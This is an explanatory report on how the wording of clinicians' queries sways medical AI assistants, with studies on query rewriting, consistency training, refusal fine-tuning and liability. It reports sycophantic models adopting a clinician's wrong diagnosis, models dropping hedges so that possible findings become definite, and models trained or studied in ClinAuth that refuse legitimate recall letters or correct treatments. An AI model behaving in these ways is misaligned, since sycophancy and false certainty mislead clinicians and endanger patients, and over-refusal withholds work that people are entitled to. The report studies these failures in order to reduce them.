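In all five models, neutral wording produced shorter lists that had a higher share of plausible diagnoses but left out more of the likely and dangerous ones. For a patient with an undiagnosed clot, those omissions (last column) matter more than the list's length or its share of plausible diagnoses.

The closing question may explain much of this result. The rewriter had instructions to ask only for the most likely diagnosis, not a list of possibilities, so shorter answers were to be expected, and a shorter list usually covers less. GPT-4.1-mini's lists shrank by 17%, and its coverage of dangerous conditions fell by 18%. When the researchers neutralized only the messages' content, such as guesses and irrelevant details, the results barely changed. Changing only the format or only the tone had a larger effect. A rewrite that ended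 with "What could explain this, and what must be ruled out?" might have given quite different figures.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of hiding a suspected diagnosis. The rewriter was told to keep a patient's guess in the form "the patient wonders if X". But the extractor was told to skip questions, and the checker was told to object to any diagnosis missing from the extracted list, so it is unclear how often a guess remained in the rewritten question.

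Neutral wording also affected how the models expressed doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 said it lacked the information for a diagnosis in 68.3% of answers to the original messages and 22.8% of answers to the neutral ones. With GPT-4.1-mini, the share of diagnoses with unsupported claims about the patient rose from 38.8% to 76.7%. A model that expresses less doubt and assumes more about the patient seems less cautious, though Li and colleagues describe this behaviour as more cautious. A model may treat a case summary in clinical style as complete even when the patient's message left out much of the history.

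The reference lists are imperfect because models wrote them. Two clinicians checked 50 cases, and in ten of them both clinicians added at least one dangerous diagnosis that the models had missed. Low coverage isn't always a fault, since the physicians' own replies had the lowest coverage. Physicians tend to name the one or two conditions they would act on. The researchers argue that the right balance depends on the user and the task, and they don't call either version better.

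Clinicians' queries contain less anxiety and more shorthand than patients' messages, so these effects may differ in size for clinicians. But a designer who rewrites queries should expect the new closing question to change the answer, and should test that question as carefully as the rest of the rewrite.

### When the rewrite changes the facts

A rewrite can also alter the case description. The most worrying errors involve hedges, because a hurried reader can easily miss that "possible infiltrate" has become "infiltrate". Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often models change the certainty of a statement. They collected 1,200 hospital documents containing 9,184 statements that expressed a level of certainty, from "no evidence of" through "likely" and "possible" to "rule out". Three models then wrote either a handoff summary for another clinician or a plain-language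 version for the patient.

| When the model kept the condition in its text | Handoff summary | Handoff summary, told to preserve uncertainty | Patient version, told to preserve uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of certainty unchanged | 43% to 46% | 56% to 63% | 43% to 48% |
| Marker removed, leaving a definite statement | 38% to 42% | 24% to 29% | 34% to 40% |

The ranges cover the three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). Nearly all the errors made a statement sound more certain. The models made statements less certain in only about 2% of cases.

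When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how certain a statement was, it chose the correct level out of five 78.4% of the time. The model could apparently recognize many hedges that it dropped while writing. A second pass that only checks the hedges might catch some of these errors. Ordinary software could also check that every hedging phrase in the original appears in the rewrite, and the researchers' list of 91 phrases would be a reasonable start.

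These figures probably overstate the risk for a short query, because a model has to cut text to summarize a document of several hundred words but can keep a 40-word query the same length. About a third of the marked statements were firm negatives, not hedges. The researchers also identified the statements automatically, and reviewers judged only 82% of a sample correct, so some apparent changes may be measurement errors. But the direction of the summarization errors is still a problem for query normalization, because the same error would turn the chest X-ray's "possible infiltrate" into a firm finding.

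Results are more encouraging when the model only has to clean up the language. In *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models*, Hier, Carrithers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 standardize 1,618 notes from a neurology clinic. Per note, it expanded about 16 abbreviations, corrected five grammatical and three spelling errors, and replaced three nonstandard terms. It also sorted the text under standard headings, including one for the doctor's impression. Each note took about 20 seconds and cost between 1 and 10 US cents.

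The researchers compared 20 of the notes with the originals in detail and found no lost content. This is reassuring, but the sample is too small to be conclusive. If 14% of all the standardized notes had lost something, a sample of 20 would still include none of them about 5% of the time ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). Completeness also received the lowest of the five quality ratings, at 4.04 out of 5, and GPT-4 helped to rate its own output.

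Even careful cleaning can change the meaning. One published replacement changes "feeling blue" to "symptoms of depression", which turns a patient's words into a clinical interpretation. Another example in the instructions expands "MS" to "multiple sclerosis". That is safe in a clinic that mostly treats the disease, but elsewhere "MS" may mean mental status or morphine sulfate. Hier and colleagues accept that a model can't resolve such terms when the context is unclear. Their instructions sensibly kept the short form of common abbreviations in parentheses after the full one. An interface that did this on screen would let the clinician quickly catch a wrong expansion.

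### Giving the diagnosis to a second model

Another way to protect the diagnosis from the user's opinion is to have one model talk to the user and another make the diagnosis. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested this with 1,273 exam cases and a simulated patient. In the biased version, the patient believed a wrong diagnosis and emphasized whatever supported it, without leaving out the other facts. Six models each held a three-round conversation with the patient and then chose one of four answers. In the two-model version, the reasoning model o1-mini read the whole conversation and chose the answer instead.

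With biased patients, the two-model version was 9.7 to 38.7 percentage points more accurate for five of the six models, and 1.0 point less accurate for GPT-4o. The following figures add the loss caused by bias, which is the difference between accuracy with ordinary patients and accuracy with biased ones:

| Model that talked to the patient | Accuracy with biased patients: it also chose the answer | Accuracy with biased patients: o1-mini chose | Loss caused by bias: it also chose the answer | Loss caused by bias: o1-mini chose |
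|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8% | 75.5% | 7.0 points | 5.5 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5% | 67.3% | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 35.5% | 65.8% | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 72.8% | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 67.2% | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0% | 63.7% | 39.0 | 14.8 |

Zuo and colleagues' results favour using a strong model throughout. When o1-mini both held the conversation and chose the answer, it was right 85.1% of the time with biased patients and lost only 2.1 points to bias. It did better alone than in any of the six pairs. Zuo and colleagues credit the separation of conversation from diagnosis, but their results don't show that it helps, because o1-mini was a better diagnostician than most of the models it replaced.

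The second model was not independent either, because it read everything the biased patient and the first model had said. To make it independent, the software would have to pass on only the findings. That requires another extraction step, with the same risk of losing a fact or a hedge.

The researchers also tried changing the models' instructions instead of the conversation. Telling the models to separate objective facts from subjective content, in effect asking them to rewrite the question internally, lowered accuracy in four of the six models and raised it by at most 2.5 points in the other two. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy in all six by 2.5 to 5.5 points. The models tested are all old and the simulated patients were unusually stubborn, so current assistants would probably lose less accuracy even without these instructions.

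### Comparing answers instead of rewriting questions

Answering the query both with and without the clinician's hypothesis avoids the choice between using the opinion and ignoring it. The right diagnosis appears in at least one of the two answers at least as often as in the better of them:

$$P(A \cup B) \ge \max\{P(A), P(B)\}.$$

Showing both lists therefore keeps the advantage that Lopez and colleagues found for answers from the case alone, which helps a clinician who has missed the diagnosis, and the benefit of sharing the hypothesis, which helps one who has thought of it. But the clinician has to read both lists, and an unfamiliar diagnosis in the second may seem irrelevant.

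Some of the differences will be noise. If the software runs each version several times, it can highlight only the differences that persist. This raises the cost and may lengthen the wait, although the runs can happen in parallel.

Lopez and colleagues used repeated runs to filter out harmful advice. Their majority filter keeps a recommended next step only if it appears in more than half of 20 answers to the same query. Averaged over 21 model variants, the filter cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, and ten variants then repeated none. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which had each repeated 77.8% without the filter, still repeated about 30% and 33% with it. The filter kept 73.1% of the helpful steps that an expert had suggested and removed 20.5%.

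Because the 32.1% covers 20 answers, the improvement over a single answer is smaller. For some steps, the filter makes matters worse. If a step appears in any one answer with probability $p$, the chance that it passes is

$$\sum_{k=11}^{20} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}.$$

A harmful step with $p = 0.2$ almost never passes the filter, but one with $p = 0.7$ passes 95% of the time, so the clinician would see the second step more often than without the filter.

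A majority vote also removes rare warnings. Suppose the assistant recommends a test for pulmonary embolism in 40% of its answers to the slanted query in the running example. The filtered answer then has only a 13% chance of including the test. A hospital should therefore use the filter on risky actions, such as drugs, procedures and discharge, but not on dangerous diagnoses or the tests for them, where one mention in 20 answers may be reason enough to tell the clinician.

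### Who gives an opinion first

An interface can control when the model and the clinician see each other's opinions, instead of changing the words of a query. The trial by Everett and colleagues compared two orders for sharing these opinions. In both, the customized GPT-4 system analysed the case and could then produce a table listing each candidate diagnosis, whether the clinician, the AI or both had proposed it, and a short critique. Overall scores did not differ clearly between the two orders, but the trial was too small to detect differences below about ten points.

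When the doctors answered first, the system read their opinion and often repeated it. Its next steps included all of the doctor's in 52% of a sample of these cases, compared with 24% when the system went first. Even so, the doctors usually kept or improved their decisions after seeing the system's analysis. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12.

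In the trial, the AI left out the comparison table in about 10% of the cases where doctors answered first. Six of the 43 doctors in that group did not always follow the procedure, and some pasted in only the case without their own answers. A designer can avoid both problems by having ordinary software build the table and control the order, instead of relying on the model and the clinician to follow instructions.

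The doctor may anchor on the AI's answer if the AI goes first, and the AI may anchor on the doctor's if the doctor does. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's answer first when a model readily agrees with the user. But a separate field for the doctor's hypothesis could prevent both problems. The doctor would fill it in before seeing any of the AI's output, and the software would withhold it from the model until the model had completed its first answer. Neither group in the trial worked this way, because the doctors either saw the AI's analysis before answering or pasted their answers into the system before it had produced one.

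Evidence from another system suggests that doctors can still benefit from an AI's suggestions after committing to a diagnosis. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists diagnosed cases before seeing an AI's suggestions, while residents used the AI as they worked. Both groups were substantially more accurate with the AI than without it. The two groups had different levels of training, so the results can't show which order is better.

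Recording the clinician's hypothesis first would also let a hospital measure how often its assistant agrees with right and wrong diagnoses, once the final diagnoses are known. With ordinary free-text queries, someone would have to infer afterwards what the clinician had believed.

### The argument over rewriting

One argument for automatic rewriting is that it works even when the clinician is tired, rushed or unaware of the problem. Experiments by Lopez and colleagues showed that telling the model to work independently is a weak alternative. *SWAY* (2026), a study of how wording affects sycophancy, cites controlled experiments in which models were much more sycophantic after statements than after questions, and more so when the user wrote in the first person. A rewrite that turned "I think this is CHF" into "What could this be?" would remove both features. It would also give two doctors with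 the same patient more similar answers.

Opponents of rewriting reply that the clinician's opinion is often the best evidence in the query. Always deleting it would prevent the harm of bad suggestions but also lose the benefit of good ones. Rewriting also adds a new source of mistakes. If the interface drops "possible" or the current dose of furosemide without showing the clinician the change, the clinician cannot correct it and may still be held responsible for the result.

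*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating? (2026)* gives some support to both sides. The researchers removed a tiny set of model parameters that supported sycophancy. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also made less use of corrections from reliable sources. Models apparently use much of the same machinery to accept false beliefs and valid corrections. This is a reason to control what a model reads instead of trying to make it ignore opinions, but also a reason not to delete the clinician's opinion permanently, because a model can't learn from an opinion it never receives.

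Opponents of silent rewriting have the better case, but supporters are right that the model should be able to answer without seeing the clinician's opinion. A separate field for the clinician's hypothesis meets both concerns, because the model first answers from the clinician's own description of the patient and then receives the full hypothesis.

If clinicians prefer a single text box, the software could mark the phrase that appears to be a hypothesis and withhold it, leaving everything else as typed. In the running example, it would grey out "likely CHF exacerbation again, ok to double the Lasix?" and prompt the clinician for earlier flare-ups and current drugs. A clinician can check a deletion more easily than a paraphrase. This design needs testing, especially on phrases such as "known CHF", which name a disease but belong in the history.

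### Finding out what a product does

Before choosing a product, a hospital should ask the vendor whether the software changes a query before the search, before the answer, or both. It should also ask whether the clinician can see the changed version and whether the log keeps the original. Saying that the product "optimizes" queries would be too vague, since that could mean anything from correcting spelling to replacing the question.

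Rewriting the query for the search is less risky than rewriting it for the answer, provided that the model still receives the original. In the running example, an extra search for "sudden breathlessness after knee replacement" could find documents about clots that a search in the clinician's own words would miss. The worst likely result of a badly worded extra search is a few irrelevant passages.

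The hospital can also test the assistant by asking it to repeat a query word for word. If "SOB" comes back as "shortness of breath", the software may have rewritten the query, or the model may have expanded the abbreviation while repeating it. Several tries with odd but harmless misspellings would make the result clearer. The test can't detect a rewrite that the product uses only for searching, so it doesn't replace asking the vendor or inspecting the logs.

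### Matching the design to the task

When a clinician asks about a dose or a drug interaction for a patient with a confirmed diagnosis, the software should leave the query as written. The diagnosis is then a fact about the patient, and removing it would make the question impossible to answer.

The running example looks like such a query, but the diagnosis is only suspected. The software can't reliably tell a confirmed diagnosis from a suspected one, so a clarifying question is most useful here. The clinician can answer "Is the heart failure flare-up confirmed or suspected?" with one click. If the answer is "suspected", the assistant can give its own list of causes before it discusses the dose. Li and colleagues also suggest clarifying questions when a message lacks necessary diagnostic information, which neutral wording can't supply.

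For an open diagnostic problem, a separate field works best, and the first question should ask for both the likely causes and the dangerous ones. When the clinician is choosing between two known candidates, the query should name both, because the clinician wants them compared. If a mistake would be serious, the software can also answer without seeing the candidates, to check whether a third possibility appears.

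Asking clinicians to approve a full rewrite makes most sense when they have time to read it and the original is hard to follow, such as a long referral letter full of local abbreviations. It works poorly in an emergency, where a doctor with a breathless patient is unlikely to proofread a paragraph but could glance at two short lists and see that one includes a clot.

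## Training clinicians and training models

Many clinicians will keep typing into a single plain text box, however good other interfaces become. Their hospital can teach them to write better queries, and the developer can train the model so that its answers depend less on their wording. Researchers have tested this kind of model training repeatedly, though mostly on small models and multiple-choice questions. They seem to have done little research on whether a course changes what clinicians type.

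### What a course would teach

A course would teach clinicians to ask for an independent list of diagnoses first, state findings before conclusions, spell out ambiguous terms and mark uncertainty. The experiments on wording support these habits.

A teacher could demonstrate the first habit in a few minutes. Half the group sends the assistant the query from the running example, ending "likely CHF exacerbation again, ok to double the Lasix?" The other half sends the same findings and history with an open question about what could explain them. The group then compares how many answers in each half mention pulmonary embolism.

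If training time is short, how clinicians phrase the question probably deserves most of it. Alkaeed and colleagues tried ten kinds of rewording on small models, and rephrasing the question itself was consistently among the most disruptive. Expanding or shortening abbreviations generally mattered less, but the study used exam questions, which presumably contain few of the local terms that cause trouble in hospital notes.

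### Published advice and tested effects

Doctors can easily find advice on writing prompts. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, Meskó (2023) presented prompt writing as a skill to learn in *Prompt Engineering as an Important Emerging Skill for Medical Professionals*. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller tutorial with five principles: be specific, give relevant context, refine the prompt step by step, protect privacy and fairness, and ask for evidence. One of its example prompts, which is close to what the experiments support, describes a 50-year-old man with chest pain and asks for possible diagnoses, starting with the life-threatening ones, with key features and tests for each.

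None of the five principles deals with the clinician's own suspected diagnosis, and some of the techniques could make steering worse. In the tutorial, Liu and colleagues advise clinicians to revise a prompt when the answer seems incomplete or clinically implausible. A doctor who is sure a patient has heart failure might find an answer about clots implausible and keep revising until the assistant agrees. They also suggest submitting the same prompt three to five times and looking for a majority. If the query is slanted, all the answers could endorse the same mistake, and Liu and colleagues do warn that a consensus may still reflect the model's bias. They drew their advice from the literature and their own practice, and did not test whether clinicians who follow it get better answers.

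A step-by-step prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by five points, and Spitzer and colleagues cite this gain as a reason to teach doctors about prompting. But the researchers wrote the prompt themselves, so the gain doesn't show that a course would lead radiologists to write it. A developer could also put the prompt's step-by-step instruction in the model's hidden instructions, where it would reach every user without any teaching.

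Randomized evidence that prompt training changes clinicians' queries, let alone patients' outcomes, is hard to find. *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* evaluated a three-hour workshop that combined prompt writing with clinical reasoning and awareness of cognitive bias, much like the course described above. The study had no control group, and the students reported their own AI literacy and attitudes. Students may well rate themselves higher just after a workshop even if their later queries don't change.

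Qualified doctors may get far less training time. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop on appraising AI that each internal medicine resident attended once, in place of a journal club session. All 60 physicians in the randomized trial *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had AI training, as did all 44 in Qazi and colleagues' trial of flawed advice, so neither trial can isolate the effect of the training.

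A trial of the course itself could be quite small if it measured queries. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}{\delta^2},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average rate across the two groups and $\delta$ the difference to detect. Suppose 70% of untrained clinicians name their suspected diagnosis in the first message, and a course cuts this to 35%. About 33 clinicians per group would be enough to detect the change.

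Showing that the course improves the assistant's answers would take a much larger trial. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, misleading input lowered the chance of listing the right diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, so this course would recover about 0.35 × 5.4 = 1.9 points in cases where the clinician was wrong. If the assistant otherwise lists the right diagnosis about 70% of the time, detecting that gain would require roughly 9,400 such cases per group. A hospital could reasonably start with the small trial, because the course can't improve answers through clinicians' queries unless it changes those queries.

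### Consistency training, step by step

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to queries that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. The developer first collects pairs with the same facts and different wording. For the running example, one query could end "what could explain this?" and the other "I think it's CHF, what could explain this?" The model answers both, and training penalizes any difference between the answers. In general form, the developer minimizes

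$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Big[D\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big].$$

The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model answers well. The neutral query is $x$ and the slanted one is $x'$, and $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ gives the probability of each possible answer to $x$. The divergence $D$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the query pairs, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much consistency matters relative to the task.

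Suppose the model raises pulmonary embolism in 70% of its answers to the neutral query and 40% of its answers to the slanted one. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice for $D$, and counting only whether the answer raises embolism, the penalty is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.6} \approx 0.18.$$

It falls to zero if the slanted query's rate rises to 70%, but also if the neutral query's rate drops to 40%, which would make the assistant consistent but worse. The task loss is supposed to prevent the second outcome.

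Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested a method that avoids the problem by fixing the target in advance. Before training starts, the original model answers the neutral query. The developer then trains the model to produce that same answer to the slanted query. With $p_0$ for the original model and $y$ for its answer, the average training loss is

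$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x')\big] = H\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

The first term on the right, the entropy $H$, measures how varied the original answers were. Training can't change it, so lowering the loss means bringing the slanted answers closer to the original neutral ones. Nobody has to write target answers by hand, but the trained model's answers can only be as good as the original neutral ones. If the model misses the clot even when asked neutrally, this method teaches it to miss the clot when the wording is slanted too.

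### Pairs that only look equivalent

The method depends on both versions in each pair containing the same information. Suppose a developer's rewriting software drops "Knee replacement 3 weeks ago" from one version of the running example. A good assistant should rank pulmonary embolism lower in that version, because an important risk factor is missing. Training on this pair would penalize the model for correctly changing its ranking and teach it to ignore recent surgery.

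Automatic checks can miss such errors. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that common similarity measures may rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as highly similar.

Models already have trouble changing their answers when the facts change. Chen, Huang and colleagues built 5,383 pairs of cases for *MedEinst* in which altered evidence should reverse the diagnosis. Even leading models often got the original case right but the altered one wrong. Developers who train models for consistency should therefore also train and test them on pairs like these.

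The clinician's suspicion is the hardest case because it may rest on findings that the clinician didn't type. Training the model to ignore the suspicion means treating the clinician's judgement as uninformative.

### What the trained models lost

Irpan and colleagues trained five models on general knowledge questions in which the user said they preferred a wrong answer. They then tested the models on a different set of questions:

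| | Resisted a wrong suggestion: before → after | Accuracy without a suggestion: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

The training helped every model, with little loss of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, improved least because it had the least room to improve, and it ran with its reasoning turned off. But every suggestion in the test was wrong, so a model that had learned to ignore users altogether would have scored just as well. The newer method in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also pairs each plain question with one that promotes an incorrect answer.

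Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested correct suggestions too. They compared four versions of the training, which match the model's answers, its internal activity, its attention to different words, or how often it gives the suggested answer. Before training, both models followed correct and incorrect suggestions more than half the time on questions they got wrong unaided. After training, they followed both far less often, so they were harder to correct as well as harder to mislead. The drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for incorrect ones.

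For a first answer, this loss may be acceptable. If training halved both effects that Lopez and colleagues measured, the assistant would list the right diagnosis 2.7 points more often when the clinician had missed it, and 10.2 points less often when the clinician had already thought of it. Each point gained matters more than each point lost, because a clinician who has already thought of the diagnosis doesn't need the assistant to supply it. The loss matters more in the second message, where the clinician deliberately adds a hypothesis or corrects a mistake and wants the assistant to take it seriously.

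Gupta and colleagues trained with suggestions placed before the question, and the protection was usually much weaker when the suggestion came after the answer options. When the suggestion came at the very end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. The clinician in the running example puts the opinion there, as many people do after describing a case. Training with suggestions in all four positions improved protection at the end of the prompt, but in one of the two models it halved the protection at the start.

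The obvious fix is to make the training target depend on whether the suggestion is right. Gupta and colleagues tried this in two ways, but mostly just weakened the training. They cite an experiment with a more promising approach, which used reinforcement learning with suggestions that were correct half the time and rewarded the model for the right answer in either case. Those models kept their performance when the suggestion was right. Gupta's own models were small, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and had to answer with a single letter, so the effects may differ in size in a leading assistant. But Gupta and colleagues also cite a similar result with two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, which became less likely to agree with users who were right.

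### Teaching a model to refuse

A developer can instead train a model to reject requests that rest on a false premise. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write a persuasive letter telling people that a drug had new side effects and that they should take another one instead. The two names were the brand and generic names of the same drug. The models could match such names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 wrote the letter in all 50 cases, and the model that refused most often did so in only 21.

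Better instructions helped the stronger models considerably. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should first recall how the two drugs were related, GPT-4o and GPT-4 refused and gave the correct reason in 47 of 50 cases. But the person writing such an instruction must know in advance which fact the model needs to recall.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, meaning that they trained them further, on 300 examples of good refusals. They tested the results on cancer drugs that were not in the training set:

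| | GPT-4o-mini: before → after | Llama 3 8B: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Refused an illogical request | 12 → 100 of 100 | 30 → 99 of 100 |
| Refused and gave the correct reason | 5 → 79 of 100 | 0 → 70 of 100 |

The tuned models also refused illogical requests about singers, writers and places, so they had learned more than a list of drug names. But they became too ready to refuse. Of 20 reasonable requests, half of them about real drug safety recalls, GPT-4o-mini carried out 15 and Llama only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. That seems generous, since a hospital would hardly accept an assistant that refused to write a quarter of its legitimate recall letters. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

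The method also suits some errors better than others. A drug can't be safer than itself, so a model that can match the drug's two names can reject a request that assumes one is safer. In the running example, heart failure is a reasonable suspicion, so the assistant needs to suggest another possibility rather than refuse.

*ClinAuth* (2026) tested whether models would challenge a senior doctor. In a simulated hospital, a model evaluated treatments proposed by an attending physician and controlled access to the patient's record. Across 20,000 simulations, leading models refused 17.08% of correct treatments and allowed 37.33% of fatal errors. The study links different training methods to different mistakes. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, while group relative policy optimization rewards answers that beat the average of several attempts. Both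 could encourage models to stay silent when given a harmful order. Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback led to needless interventions. Leading models differ in many ways besides their training method, so comparing them is not enough to establish this link.

The overall rate of harmful decisions, 27.17%, implies that about half of the simulated cases involved a harmful order. The share would be far lower in a real hospital. If one order in a thousand were fatal, a model reviewing 100,000 orders at these rates would stop about 63 fatal ones and refuse about 17,000 correct ones. Routine orders are probably easier to judge than the simulated ones, but doctors would soon learn to override a model that refused correct orders nearly that often. Developers therefore have to measure false refusals as carefully as missed errors.

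### Does medical training make a model stable?

An early test found that models trained on clinical data were especially sensitive to how doctors phrased their instructions. In *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, Ceballos-Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024) tested seven models on instructions they had collected from doctors. The performance of every model varied substantially with the phrasing.

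Two years later, the results from Alkaeed and colleagues are mixed. They compared 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using the rewordings that had passed their checks. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Each row compares a general model with a medical one of the same family and similar size:

| General → medical model | DiagnosisQA questions | MedQA questions |
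|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B → Qwen3 Biomedical | 28.3% → 18.2% | 32% → 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → MedQwen2.5 | 30.3% → 30.3% | 18% → 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → MedLLaMA3 | 20.2% → 24.2% | 26% → 29% |
| Mistral 7B → BioMistral | 28.3% → 34.3% | 27% → 28% |

The medical model was more stable in only one of the eight comparisons across these four pairs. But most differences in how often the models changed their answers were not statistically significant, so medical training doesn't reliably harm stability either. Stability also isn't enough by itself, since the model that changed its answers least often on MedQA (15%) was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got only 29% of the original questions right.

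These rewordings had no slant, so the results don't show how the models respond to a doctor's opinion. *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering* (Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, 2026) reports that medical models still give spurious medical reasons to justify a user's wrong hint. The researchers tried to correct this by adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, without retraining, but found a tension between resisting bias and retaining medical knowledge. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) applies a related method to questions about patients' records. Without that method, a 4-billion-parameter model gave in to pressure in 570 of 600 conversations. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model labelled "medical" will resist pressure.

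### Who benefits, and for how long

A course helps only the people who take it, but they can use what they learned with any product. Training the model helps everyone who uses that model, including a temporary doctor on a night shift who never took a course. A hospital usually can't retrain a commercial assistant itself, so it depends on the developer to do it. A hospital that runs a small open model on its own computers can do the training, but it must also build and check the training pairs.

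The benefits of a course fade as people leave or forget. In a three-year residency, everyone who attended a one-off session would be gone three years later. Suppose a hospital gets 80% of its permanent doctors to ask the open question first, a fifth of them leave each year, and a fifth of those who stay drop the habit. If the hospital doesn't train their replacements, only 0.8 × (0.8 × 0.8)² ≈ 33% will still ask it first after two years. A short session for every new starter, with a reminder beside the text box, would probably do more good than one long course.

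Some of the advice also goes out of date when the model changes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prompting techniques depend on the model and need retesting. For example, a rule to always give reasons would have helped with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but backfired with non-reasoning GPT-5. Withholding the suspected diagnosis until after the first answer is a safer habit to teach, because it doesn't depend on how a particular model responds to opinions.

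Model training can wear off as well. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their trained models again on harmless, unrelated data, the models became more likely to follow suggestions. So did the original models, which lacked the earlier training, so much of the increase was a general effect of fine-tuning rather than a loss of that training. An assistant can therefore become easier to sway after an update unrelated to sycophancy. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can also make its answers more or less stable. In the experiment by Alkaeed and colleagues, compression raised the share of unstable DiagnosisQA questions from 12.1% to 20.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered the share of unstable MedQA questions from 25% to 18% for Qwen2.5 7B.

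Developers need to repeat the training for each new model, using newly generated answers. Irpan and colleagues found that training Gemini 2.5 Flash on old answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it slightly worse at resisting wrong suggestions.

A hospital should therefore repeat its paired-prompt tests after every update. The tests should include correct suspicions and changed facts as well as wrong suspicions. In the running example, adding "likely CHF exacerbation again" shouldn't remove pulmonary embolism from the answer, but deleting the mention of the knee replacement should move pulmonary embolism down the list. If a later message reports that a scan found no clot, the assistant should accept the correction.

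## Who is liable when wording contributed to harm

Suppose that in the running example the assistant approves the higher dose, the clinician doubles the Lasix, and the man dies overnight from the clot in his lung. His family sues the clinician, the hospital and the assistant's developer. The developer blames the query, because the clinician named the wrong disease and asked only about a dose. The clinician replies that doctors write queries this way every day.

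No published court decision seems to have depended on how a clinician phrased a question to an AI system. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software. Its examples involve confusing interfaces, wrong outputs and malfunctioning devices. Experts still see few established precedents for how AI might change malpractice law, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). One pending suit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). But the man in that case asked ChatGPT himself, so the suit may reveal little about liability for a clinician's query.

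The basic rules of negligence are settled. How they apply to a slanted query is still a matter of argument.

### The claim against the clinician

The family has to prove that the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, that the clinician fell below the standard of care, and that this failure caused the death. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three elements in US and German law. In both countries, the standard is roughly what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances.

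The family can therefore argue that a competent doctor who knew about the fast pulse, low oxygen and recent knee operation would have tested for a clot. This argument doesn't depend on whether the clinician used the assistant, so the family doesn't need to show that the query was badly worded.

The clinician can argue that heart failure was a reasonable first suspicion, since embolism was rare among such patients in the veterans' study. But this patient had just had surgery, so the low average rate is a weak defence for not looking further.

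Relying on the assistant is also a weak defence. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, an Alabama case from 2023, physicians followed a heart-screening program that mistakenly found nothing wrong with a young patient, although congenital heart defects ran in the family. Within weeks, the patient was dead. Mello and Guha report that the court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinized the program's output or reached the right decision themselves. The ruling meant that the software's mistake didn't automatically excuse the physicians, though it was not a finding of negligence.

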